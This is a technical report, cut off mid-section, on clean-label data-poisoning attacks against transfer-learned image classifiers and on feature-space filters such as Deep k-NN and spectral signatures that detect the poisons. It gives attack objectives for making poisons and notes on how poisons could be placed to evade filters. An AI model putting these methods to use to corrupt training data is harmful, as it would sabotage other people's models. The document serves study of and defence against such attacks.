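# Filtering Poisoned Training Data in Transfer Learning with Feature-Space Representations

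## Transfer learning and how its training data are poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model later makes a mistake of the attacker's choosing. The attacker does not need to touch the finished model. The risk has grown with the practice of collecting training data from the open web, where anyone can post an image that a scraping program may collect. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large public index of web images, by buying expired domain names that the index still pointed to.

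Transfer learning builds a model around a network that somebody else has already trained. Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so a developer with a small dataset usually takes a network pretrained on a large general dataset and adapts it, which is called fine-tuning. Poisoning works unusually well in this setting, mainly because the fine-tuning dataset is small and the attacker can often get the same pretrained network. The defender can also use the network, by passing every training example through it, examining the numbers it outputs, and discarding suspicious examples before fine-tuning. These procedures are called filters, and each assumes something about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones inside the network.

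### Encoders, features and heads

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. A neural network that classifies images turns this list into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Each layer of the network computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple fixed function to the results, and passes on a new list. Training adjusts the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error with a formula called the loss, and changing every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of the loss, a list with one entry for each weight, gives that direction.

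The early layers of a trained image network respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later layers respond to larger and more abstract patterns. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the image's content. ResNet-18, a fairly small network used in most poisoning experiments, produces 512 features, and the larger InceptionV3 produces 2,048. The part of the network that produces the features is called the encoder, or feature extractor. The rest is the head, a final layer that computes one weighted sum of the features for each class.

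An image's features can serve as coordinates, which make the image a point in feature space. A good encoder puts images with similar content near one another, so pictures of frogs gather in one region and pictures of ships in another. The head then only needs flat boundaries to separate the regions. The boundaries are flat because each class score is a weighted sum, which is linear, so the points where the ship score equals the frog score form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent of a plane in 512.

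A developer can fine-tune in two ways. In head-only fine-tuning, they freeze the encoder and train a new head on the features it extracts from the new dataset. In full fine-tuning, they train both the encoder and the head. Head-only fine-tuning takes little compute and needs very little data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) sets out a benchmark with a fine-tuning set of 2,500 images, 250 for each of ten classes, and a network trained from scratch on so few images performs poorly.

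When the training set is small, a single poisoned example can have a large effect. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained a new head on InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish. The head had 2,048 weights, and the training set had 1,801 images, one of them a poison. Because there are more weights than images, some setting of the weights fits every training image exactly, including the poison, and training finds such a setting. The single poison made the model misclassify the chosen test image in all 1,099 trials. Accuracy on the rest of the test images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate should not be expected in general. With many more examples than weights, the head can no longer fit every outlier, and one poison has less effect.

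### Ships, frogs and the threat model

The standard test case comes from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019). It uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, including ships and frogs. Zhu and colleagues trained encoders on 48,000 of these images and fine-tuned on 500 others, fifty per class. The attacker slightly alters five of the fifty ship images, which still look like ships and keep the label "ship". If the attack works, the fine-tuned model labels one particular photograph of a frog as a ship, even though that photograph is unaltered and was never in the training set. The model still labels other frogs as frogs.

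The frog photograph is the target image, and its true class, frog, is the target class. Ship is the base class because the poisons are labeled as ships and the attacker wants the target image to be classified as one. The poisons are clean-label because their labels look correct, and the attack is triggerless because nobody has to mark the frog photograph to cause the error.

The original papers use "target class" in two opposite senses. Shafahi and colleagues use it for the true class of the target image, as this report does. Zhu and colleagues call ship the target class because it is the answer the attacker wants, and work on backdoors (below) generally follows the same usage. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, name frog as the target class in their experiments, but one line of their introduction defines the term as the class the attacker wants as the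 answer. A statement such as "the poisons lie among the target class" therefore has opposite meanings under the two definitions.

A threat model specifies what the attacker and defender know and can do. De Gaspari and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the fine-tuning set, the training procedure and the encoder, and can alter some training images but cannot add or remove any. The defender does not know the target image, the base class or the extent of the tampering, and has no image that is certain to be clean. Han and colleagues assume that the defender knows equally little about the attack but has a handful of examples that an expert has checked, some clean and some poisoned.

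An attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the encoder. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the strongest attack on head-only fine-tuning succeeded in 85% of trials when attacker and victim used the same encoder, and in 8.5% when the victim's network had a different design. It is still reasonable to defend against attackers who know the encoder, because many developers use the same few public networks. The usual threat model also assumes that the encoder is clean, which excludes attackers who have also poisoned the encoder.

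Two budgets limit the attacker. The first, the poison budget, is the number or share of training examples the attacker controls. In the ship and frog example, it is five images in 500, or 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1% while varying the size of the dataset, and the success of the attacks changed, with no consistent trend across attacks. A result for 1% of 500 images is therefore weak evidence about 1% of 50,000.

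The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The limit is meant to keep poisons looking natural, but it does not always do so. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an aeroplane image that became extremely noisy under the 25.5/255 limit used by Zhu and colleagues, and a cat image that became unrecognisable under the looser original rule of Shafahi and colleagues. A person checking the labels would quickly notice some published "clean-label" poisons.

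### Backdoors

Triggerless attacks are one kind of data poisoning. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by intent into untargeted attacks, which lower a model's overall accuracy; targeted attacks, such as the frog example; and backdoors.

A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger pattern. Suppose an attacker stamps a small coloured square onto some of the training pictures labelled "ship" (the attacker's label). The model learns to associate the square with ships, and later labels any picture with the square as a ship, even if it shows a frog, a dog or a truck. A backdoor works on any picture, unlike a triggerless attack, but someone has to add the square to the picture when the model is used. A triggerless attack needs no such access, but it is brittle. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that flipping the target image left to right cut the success rate of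 one triggerless attack to 7%.

In older backdoor attacks, the attacker stamps a square on pictures of frogs and trucks and labels them "ship", so a person who looks at them can see that the labels are wrong. Clean-label backdoors avoid this mismatch by stamping only pictures of real ships. This makes the attack harder, because the model can learn the label from a ship's ordinary features without relying on the square. One well-known method therefore perturbs the ship pictures to make those features less reliable. Another, the hidden-trigger backdoor, keeps the square out of the training set and alters ship pictures so that they lie very close, in feature space, to stamped pictures of another class.

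### The attack as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses changes to the training images but does not control the training, which the victim carries out. The attack is therefore one optimisation problem nested inside another. In the inner problem, the victim looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training set, including the poisons. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for image changes that lead the victim's training to weights with which the model classifies the frog photograph as a ship.

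Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output for image $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The training set has $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the attacker adds a change $\Delta_i$ to each image in a small subset $P$. The target image is $x^t$ and the base label, here "ship", is $y^b$. In the form that De Gaspari and colleagues use, with the dependence of one level on the other written out, the attacker solves

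$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^t;\theta^*),\,y^b\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

with $\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ for images in $P$ and $\Delta_i=0$ for all others. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, so $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the size of $P$ is the poison budget. The formula contains the whole definition of the attack. The labels $y_i$ stay as they were, which makes it clean-label. The target $x^t$ appears without any $\Delta$, which makes it triggerless.

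Nobody solves this two-level problem exactly for a deep network, because the attacker would have to trace how a small change in one pixel affects the final answer on the frog through the victim's entire training run. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put the computation for an earlier attack at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data, even though that attack traced only a couple of training steps at a time. The attacks used in most tests of filters replace the two-level problem with a substitute that takes less computation, and what a filter has to look for depends on which substitute the attacker used.

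### Feature collision: a poison on top of the target

With a frozen encoder the inner problem shrinks to fitting a linear classifier to points that do not move. Shafahi and colleagues took advantage of this with feature collision. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $x^b$ for the original ship. The poison is the image $x$ that minimises

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x^b\|^2 .$$

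The left-hand term is small when the poison's features match the frog's. The right-hand term is small when its pixels stay close to the ship's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Later work usually drops the right-hand term and imposes the hard limit $\epsilon$ instead. The resulting image looks like a ship to a person, but the head receives only its features, which are nearly the same as the frog's and are labeled "ship".

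A two-dimensional example shows what happens to the boundary. Suppose the encoder produces just two features, $u$ and $v$. Frogs cluster around $(-2,0)$ and ships around $(2,0)$, and each cluster has a radius of about 0.7. A head trained on clean data separates them with the vertical line $u=0$ and labels everything to its right a ship. The target, a slightly unusual picture of a frog, is at $(-1,2)$, above and to the right of the frog cluster but still on the frog side of the line.

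The attacker now adds an altered ship whose features land at $(-1,\,1.9)$. The vertical line leaves this point on the wrong side, and training penalises the error. The slanting line $u+v=0$ corrects the error by putting the poison on the ship side, and it still classifies both clusters correctly. The target frog, a tenth of a unit away from the poison, also falls on the ship side. The boundary has turned by 45 degrees without changing the label of any ordinary frog or ship, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the change.

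Shafahi and colleagues measured this rotation in the real feature space of their dog and fish experiment. One poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. Under full fine-tuning, the boundary moved by only fractions of a degree, and a single poison failed because the early layers adjusted until the altered image returned to its own class in feature space, while the target stayed where it was. With about fifty poisons and further measures to keep them close to the target in feature space, the attack succeeded roughly 60% of the time by moving the target's features across the nearly fixed boundary.

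Feature collision is the weakest of the attacks in common use. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, it succeeded in 22% of trials against a known, frozen encoder. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, Han and colleagues recorded success rates between 15% and 35%, depending on the perturbation budget.

### Convex and bullseye polytopes: poisons around the target

Poisons placed close to the target can still fail, because the decision boundary can sometimes pass between them and the target. Zhu and colleagues illustrate a case in which the two training points nearest the target are both poisons, yet the best separating line still leaves the target on its correct side. They propose surrounding the target with poisons instead.

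In the two-feature sketch, two altered ships at $(-1.5,3)$ and $(-0.5,1)$ can replace the colliding poison. Neither is within one unit of the frog at $(-1,2)$, but the frog is at the midpoint of the segment between them. Any straight line that leaves both poisons on the ship side also leaves the whole segment there, including the frog. With three poisons the segment becomes a triangle, and with more it becomes a many-cornered solid, the convex polytope the attack is named after.

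Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds in any number of dimensions and in both directions. Every linear classifier that gives all $k$ poisons the label "ship" also gives it to the target if, and only if, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features:

$$\phi(x^t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi(x_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1 .$$

The region that a linear classifier labels "ship" is an intersection of half-spaces, so it contains every weighted average of its points. If all the poisons lie in that region, so does any target inside their polytope. Conversely, if the target lies outside the polytope, a hyperplane separates the two, so some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target "frog". The convex polytope attack searches for poisons and weights $c_j$ that make the two sides of the equation as nearly equal as the perturbation budget allows.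 An attacker who does not know the victim's encoder does this for several substitute encoders at once.

The theorem requires the head to label the poisons themselves as ships. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested this condition for its own variant of the attack and found that, with five poisons, the fine-tuned models labeled about 84% of them as ships.

That variant, bullseye polytope, corrects a weakness in the original. Once the target is just inside the polytope, the convex polytope objective is satisfied and nothing pushes the target further in. A slightly different encoder can then shift it outside again. Aghakhani and colleagues fix every weight at $1/k$, so that the attack minimises

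$$\frac{\big\|\phi(x^t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi(x^t)\|^2}$$

and the target ends up at the average position of the poisons, the middle of the polytope. To check that centring was what helped, they also tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The more even the weights, the better the attack generally did. Fixing the weights also makes it much faster, about 47 minutes against 1,002 in one comparison.

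This attack succeeds more often with more poisons. Against victims whose exact weights the attacker did not know, the success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to about 58% with ten. A larger perturbation budget helps only up to a point. With five poisons, the success rate rose from 4.5% at a limit of roughly 2.5/255 to 33% at 7.7/255, but never got much above 43% at higher limits. Against a known encoder, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of Han and colleagues' undefended trials.

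Unlike in feature collision, only the average of the poisons has to match the frog. This difference is important for filter design because an individual poison can be some distance from the frog.

### Gradient matching: poisons that push training the same way

An attacker with no restrictions would add the frog photograph to the training set under the label "ship". During training, its gradient would push the weights in a particular direction, and the model would learn the wrong answer directly. A clean-label attacker cannot add the mislabelled frog, so Geiping and colleagues instead look for altered ship photographs whose combined gradient pushes the weights in the same direction.

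Let $g^t$ be the gradient that the frog would produce under the label "ship", and $g_i$ the gradient of the $i$-th poison under its own unchanged label. The attack minimises

$$1-\frac{\big\langle g^t,\ \sum_{i\in P} g_i\big\rangle}{\|g^t\|\ \big\|\sum_{i\in P} g_i\big\|},$$

which is zero when the two directions agree exactly. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. Geiping and colleagues show that if the training gradient stays sufficiently aligned with $g^t$, and the training steps are small enough, every step that improves the model on its training data also brings the frog closer to the label "ship". They could align the gradients at only one setting of the weights, and the theorem needs alignment almost all the way through. In a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, they found that the average alignment did stay positive throughout training.

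The formula does not include distance in feature space, and the gradients cover the weights of all layers, so the attack is suitable for networks trained from scratch, where collision and polytope attacks mostly fail. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the attack compromised a newly trained ResNet-18 80% of the time by altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255.

Filters for transfer learning meet it in a different setting, with the encoder frozen, and there the algebra simplifies. Take a head with two classes, trained with the standard logistic loss. If the current head gives an altered ship with features $z_i$ a probability $p_i$ of being a ship, the gradient for its weights is $-(1-p_i)\,z_i$. The frog under the label "ship" has a gradient of the same form with its own features $z^t$. Matching the directions then means that

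$$\sum_{i\in P}(1-p_i)\,z_i\quad\text{points the same way as}\quad z^t .$$

This is close to the bullseye condition. A weighted sum of the poisons' features has to line up with the frog's features, and the poisons that the head does not yet classify as ships get the most weight. So the objective acts through feature space when only the head is trained, even though it has no explicit feature-space term.

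### Which frog, and what the alteration leaves behind

The success of targeted poisoning varies a lot with the image attacked and the classes involved. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, trying to get each of 100 aeroplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but it varied widely between attacks: 59% worked in all eight trials, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials. Images that a clean model classifies correctly throughout its training are harder to attack. Aghakhani and colleagues averaged 41% across all ninety pairs of classes and 47% for getting frogs classified as ships, so the usual example in this literature is somewhat easier for the attacker than a typical pair.

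An attack that alters images can succeed against a frozen encoder only if it changes their features, because the head receives only features and labels. If an altered ship had exactly the same features as the original, fine-tuning would proceed as if the image were unaltered, and the frog would still be classified as a frog. This guarantee does not hold for full fine-tuning or training from scratch, because the features themselves change as the model learns. Geiping and colleagues report that, in a network trained from scratch on their poisons, the poisoned images were distributed in feature space much like clean ones.

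Even with a frozen encoder, the argument shows only that the poisons moved, not how far or whether the movement stands out from the ordinary spread of ships, which includes some unusual images. A colliding poison should lie next to a frog. The poisons at a polytope's corners may each lie in fairly empty space, and matched gradients constrain only a weighted sum. Each filter therefore relies on its own assumption about what trace the alteration leaves in feature space.

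## Comparing each example with its nearest neighbours

A colliding poison is labelled "ship", but most of the points around it in feature space are frogs. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared in 2019, uses this mismatch to find poisons. Its filter adapts the k-nearest-neighbours rule, a classification method from the 1950s that gives a new example the most common label among the $k$ training examples closest to it. Deep k-NN applies the rule to examples that already have labels and removes those whose labels differ from the one the rule gives.

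The defender first passes every training image through the pretrained encoder and records its features. For each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, they measure the straight-line distance in feature space to every other image and take the set $S_k(i)$ of the $k$ closest. They then count how many of these neighbours carry each label $c$:

$$n_c(i)=\#\{\,j\in S_k(i): y_j=c\,\},\qquad\text{and keep } x_i \text{ if } n_{y_i}(i)=\max_c\, n_c(i).$$

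An image stays if its own label is the most common among its neighbours or ties for most common, even if that label does not have a majority.

In the two-feature sketch, with frogs around $(-2,0)$ and ships around $(2,0)$, the colliding poison at $(-1,\,1.9)$ is about 2.1 units from the centre of the frogs and 3.6 from the centre of the ships. Its nearest neighbours are frogs, so the filter removes it.

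The defender does not need to know the target image, the base class or the type of attack, but must trust most of the labels. This assumption is reasonable against clean-label attacks. Some other neighbour methods, such as local outlier scores, ignore labels and measure how isolated a point is.

In feature space, a colliding poison closely resembles a frog image labelled "ship" by mistake. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, used nearest neighbours to find such accidental label errors and reported that the choice of $k$ made little difference. The choice matters much more against poisoning, because an attacker can place several poisons with the same label close together, where they count as votes for one another's label.

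### How many neighbours to count

Suppose the attacker has $P$ poisons, all labelled "ship" and all in the same part of feature space. Each has at most $P-1$ other poisons among its $k$ nearest neighbours. If $k$ is greater than $2P$, more than half of those neighbours are not poisons, and if they are frogs, the poison loses the vote. With 5 poisons among 50 frogs and $k=50$, a poison's neighbours are the other 4 poisons and 46 frogs.

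A smaller $k$ can fail even when there are many frogs. In the polytope version of the sketch, the poisons are at $(-1.5,3)$ and $(-0.5,1)$, about 2.24 units apart. No frog can be closer than 2.34 units to the upper poison, so the upper poison's nearest neighbour is the other poison, and the filter keeps it with $k=1$. With $k=3$, two of its three nearest neighbours are frogs, so the filter removes it.

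Aghakhani and colleagues tested the filter against bullseye polytope on the standard 500-image fine-tuning set, averaging over 50 target frogs and eight encoders.

| Neighbours counted ($k$) | Poisons removed, of 5 | Attack success rate, 5 poisons | Poisons removed, of 10 | Attack success rate, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
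| 6 | 4.2 | 8.3% | 4.8 | 40.0% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 0% | 8.9 | 8.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

The attack stops working when $k$ is about twice the number of poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues saw the same pattern with 25 poisons. The older convex polytope attack was easier to stop at small $k$. With five poisons, setting $k = 1$ cut its success rate from 37% to 7%.

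If $k>2P$, "ship" cannot be the label of a majority of the neighbours, but it could still be the most common label if the remaining neighbours were split among frogs, birds and deer. Peri and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, because the encoder grouped the classes well and a poison's neighbourhood usually contained only ships and frogs.

Not knowing $P$ is a reason for the defender to choose a large $k$, but if $k$ is too large, the filter removes clean images. In a dataset with ten classes of 50 images, a clean frog image has at most 49 neighbours with its own label. Once $k$ is large enough for the neighbourhood to include all 50 images of the next-nearest class, that class outvotes the frogs by 50 to 49. If $k$ is 499, every image has 49 neighbours with its own label and 50 with each of the others, so the filter removes the whole dataset.

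Peri and colleagues varied $k$ against convex polytope attacks with five poisons to find the best range. Protection began to level off at $k=10$, and above $k=50$, the size of a class, the attack failed on all eight encoders. Test accuracy fell slightly once $k$ passed twice the class size, and sharply once it passed four times. They recommend setting $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class, or 50 to 100 here.

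### When the poisons outnumber the frogs

The rule also works only if there are enough frogs to outvote the poisons. Suppose the attacker can add images and puts 70 poisoned ships among the same 50 frogs. If the two are evenly mixed, a poison's 50 nearest neighbours are about 29 poisons and 21 frogs, so the rule keeps it. Raising $k$ to 119 includes all the other poisons and frogs, but "ship" still has the majority, 69 to 50. A larger $k$ cannot help, because there are no more frogs and no other class has more than 50 images.

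At $k=119$, each clean frog has 49 frogs and 70 poisons as neighbours, so the filter removes the frogs and keeps the poisons. Poisons begin to survive when there are 51 of them, because each then has 50 neighbours of each kind and the filter keeps it on a tie. "Ship" has become the most common label in that part of feature space, so a vote among neighbours can only return "ship". Aghakhani and colleagues found that, in practice, most poisons passed the filter when the fine-tuning set held fewer images of the target's class than poisons.

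They also tried photographs of flowers as targets, which belonged to none of the ten classes. No cluster of correctly labelled flowers surrounds such a target, so the clean images near the poisons have a mix of labels and are less likely to outvote them. With $k=50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required a $k$ above 150, which discarded more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

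When every class has 50 images, an attacker who can only alter existing images can make at most 50 poisons from the ships, so the poisons cannot outnumber the frogs. Real datasets often have unequal classes, and Peri and colleagues tested the filter when the target's class is the smallest. They kept the other nine classes at 50 images, reduced the number of frogs, and set $k$ to 100. The filter became less reliable once there were fewer than about 35 frogs, even though the attacker had only five poisons.

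The likely reason is that the vote included clean ships. With 35 frogs and $k=100$, the neighbourhood extends well beyond the frogs. If it includes all 45 clean ships, a poison has 49 neighbours labelled "ship", counting the 4 other poisons, and 35 labelled "frog". With 50 frogs, "frog" would have won by 50 votes to 49.

They fix this by copying the images of each smaller class until it matches the largest one. If the largest class has $N$ images and another has $n$, each image in the smaller class appears $N/n$ times. For example, if the largest class has 50 images and the frog class has 25, each frog image appears twice. With the copies, the filter stopped nearly every attack at every class ratio they tried, and test accuracy also rose by about 8% at the lower ratios.

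In principle, copying also fixes the example with 70 poisons. The poisons bring the ship class from 50 to 120, so the defender copies frogs until their class also has 120. Among a poison's neighbours, frogs then outnumber examples labelled ship by 120 to 69, or by 120 to 119 if all the clean ships are included. But $k$ has to grow with the larger class, and Peri and colleagues tested copying with only five poisons. They did not test poisons in a small class, where copying also multiplies the poisons.

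### Centroid distance and one-class SVMs

Peri and colleagues compared Deep k-NN with three simpler filters. Two of them look for unusual members of a class without comparing it to other classes. The centroid-distance filter, which they call the L2-norm outlier defence, averages the features of all $s$ images with a given label to find the centroid, then removes a fixed fraction $q$ of the class, choosing the images farthest away:

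$$\mathbf{c}=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\phi(x_j),\qquad\text{remove the } \lfloor q s\rfloor \text{ images with the largest } \|\phi(x_j)-\mathbf{c}\|.$$

The filter removes this quota from every class, poisoned or not. Peri and colleagues adapted the filter from earlier work on poisoning that was not specific to neural networks.

The poisons also shift the centroid. Let $a$ be the share of the ship class that is poisoned, and $D$ the distance between the average poison and the average clean ship. The centroid lies on the line between these two averages, $aD$ from the clean average and $(1-a)D$ from the poison average. When 5 of 50 ships are poisons, the average poison is nine times as far from the centroid as the average clean ship. When 25 are poisons, the two distances are equal, and the filter loses the difference it relies on.

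In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, the quota caused problems well before that point. With ten bullseye poisons among 50 ships, a quota of 10% removed five images, all of them poisons. The filter had ranked the images correctly, but five poisons remained and the attack still succeeded 37.5% of the time. Lowering the success rate to 3% required a quota of 18%, or 90 images across the ten classes. With 25 poisons, discarding 40% of the dataset lowered the success rate only from 75% to 70%. Each clean ship the filter removes also gives the remaining poisons more influence over training.

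The second filter, a one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), fits a boundary around most of a class in feature space and flags whatever falls outside. Peri and colleagues used a radial kernel, which measures similarity by distance and allows a curved boundary, and chose a setting intended to leave about 1% of the class outside. Their third filter removes images at random, as a control.

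### What the 2019 experiments found

For feature collision, Peri and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, a modified AlexNet, on clean CIFAR-10 images. They picked 50 images from the base class, blended a faint copy of the target image into each, and optimised each image to collide with the target. They repeated this 16 times to make 800 poisons, and tested each set of 50 separately. They set $k$ to 5,000, the number of training images in each CIFAR-10 class.

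For the convex polytope attack, they used Zhu and colleagues' ship and frog setup, with five poisons for each target image, for a total of 510 poisons in 102 sets. They tested eight encoder architectures. The attacker had used six of these, with different weights, to make the poisons, but had not used the other two. Here they set $k$ to 50. In both experiments they counted only sets of poisons that succeeded without a filter.

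| Filter | Feature collision: poisons removed, of 800 | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Convex polytope: poisons removed, of 510 | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Centroid distance | 395 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 | 9.1% | 99% |
| One-class SVM | 168 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| Random removal | 84 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

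Deep k-NN stopped every attack and removed fewer clean images than any other filter. It also gave the highest test accuracy in the convex polytope experiment, 93.9%, compared with 93.4% for centroid distance and 91.3% for random removal. Peri and colleagues also tried adversarial training instead of filtering. This method trains the encoder on images altered to raise its loss, so that small changes to an image affect the encoder less. It stopped 98.6% of the convex polytope attacks, but accuracy fell to 85.2%.

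The centroid-distance filter caught about half of the poisons in the feature collision experiment and nearly all of them in the convex polytope experiment. Peri and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Class size probably accounts for much of the difference. In the feature collision experiment, the filter removed 1% of a class of about 5,000, or 50 images, and there were 50 poisons. In the convex polytope experiment, the share of clean images lost is consistent with the filter removing 10% of the class, or five images, and there were five poisons. The filter could catch every poison only if all of them were farther from the centroid than every clean image in their class, which is much less likely with 5,000 clean images than with 45.

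Clean images took an average of about 25 of the 50 places in the first experiment, so roughly 0.5% of the clean images in the class were farther out than many of the poisons. In a class with 45 clean ships, 0.5% is less than one image. Poisons that stood out equally well in both experiments could therefore produce both results, without any difference between the attacks.

The one-class SVM did poorly in both, possibly because its curved boundary can separately enclose a tight group of poisons, which then counts as a normal part of the class.

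Random removal eliminated only 9% of the convex polytope poisons but stopped a third of the attacks. Removing a tenth of the images at random eliminates at least one of five poisons in about 41% of trials, so removing a single poison often seems to be enough to stop the attack. The one-class SVM removed more than twice as many poisons as random removal but stopped slightly fewer attacks, so the share of poisons removed is an imperfect measure of protection.

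The filter removed only 0.6% of clean images in the feature collision experiment, but it would probably remove more in transfer learning. The network classified only about 75% of unseen test images correctly. If the clean training images had also been new to it, many more of them should have had neighbours from other classes. The network had probably already trained on these images and learned to group them by label. In the convex polytope experiment, the fine-tuning images were new to the encoders, and the filter removed 4.3% of the clean ones.

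Aghakhani and colleagues' tests suggest that this loss has little to do with the attack. Once $k$ was large enough to catch the poisons, Deep k-NN removed about 21 clean images from the 500-image dataset, whether there were five poisons or ten. The encoder presumably places these images among another class even without an attack, so a defender with an untouched dataset should expect to lose a similar number. With five poisons, only about one in five removed images was a poison.

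Peri and colleagues tested the filter against small numbers of poisons, at most a tenth of one class, and it did less well in later tests with more poisons by De Gaspari and colleagues and by Han and colleagues. The attackers in the 2019 experiments also didn't try to evade the filter. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker could do this simply by placing extra poisons close to the existing ones, so that they vote for one another. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had already shown that attacks planned with filters in mind can get past several common types, including one based on nearest neighbours. Their attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, and adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%.

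## Looking for unusual directions and clusters within a class

Deep k-NN compares each example with neighbours from every class. Other filters examine the examples with each label separately and look for signs of two groups instead of one. The centroid-distance filter is a simple case, but it weighs every direction in feature space equally, so small differences in hundreds of directions can hide a large shift in one. Suppose clean ships vary independently in 512 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Their squared distance from the centroid averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A poison shifted 5 units in a single direction is far outside the normal range in that direction, but the shift adds only 25 to its squared distance.

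The filters in this section search for that one direction, or for the split between the two groups. They were designed to catch backdoors, mostly the older kind with visibly wrong labels, where the ship class contains real ships and a smaller group of trucks stamped with the trigger.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which a class varies most. The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset. For each label, they take the features $\phi(x_i)$ of its $n$ examples from a late layer of this network, subtract the centroid $\mathbf{c}$, and find the unit vector $v$ along which the centred features have the greatest variance. Each example's score is its squared distance from the centroid along $v$:

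$$v=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u\cdot(\phi(x_i)-\mathbf{c})\big)^2,\qquad \tau_i=\big(v\cdot(\phi(x_i)-\mathbf{c})\big)^2 .$$

Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, gives $v$. The filter removes the highest-scoring examples in every class, and the defender trains a network from scratch on the rest.

The method works if the poisons cause most of the variance along some direction. As before, let $a$ be the share of the class that is poisoned and $D$ the distance between the average poison and the average clean example. The centroid is $aD$ from the clean average and $(1-a)D$ from the poison average, so the gap between the groups adds

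$$(1-a)(aD)^2+a\big((1-a)D\big)^2=a(1-a)D^2$$

to the variance along the line that joins them.

If 5% of the examples in a class are poisons, and their mean is 10 away from the clean mean, the gap adds $0.05\times0.95\times100=4.75$ to the variance in that direction. If both groups have a variance of 1 in that direction and 3 in another, the total variances are 5.75 and 3. The vector $v$ therefore points toward the poisons, which score about 90 on average, while clean examples score a little over 1.

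At distance 3, the gap adds only 0.43 to the variance. The total variance in the poisons' direction is then 1.43, less than the 3 in the other direction, so $v$ follows the other direction. The poisons look like everything else along it, and the filter removes whichever examples are extreme there. With these variances, $v$ switches to the poisons' direction at a distance of about 6.5. The switch requires a larger distance when there are fewer poisons. If they make up 1% of the class, they have to be more than 14 units away.

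Tran and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees separation. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of each group, clean or poisoned, in any direction. If $a$ is below one half and

$$D^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{a},$$

there is a cut-off such that less than a share $a$ of the clean examples lie beyond it along $v$, and less than a share $a$ of the poisons lie within it. With 5% poisons, removing everything beyond the cut-off would catch more than 95% of them and cost less than 5% of the clean examples.

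The proof first shows that a gap this large contributes enough to the variance to align $v$ with it, so at least two-thirds of the squared distance between the averages lies along $v$. The averages are therefore at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{a}$ apart along $v$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can be far from its average, at most a share $a$ of either group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{a}$ from its own average in this direction, so the groups barely overlap.

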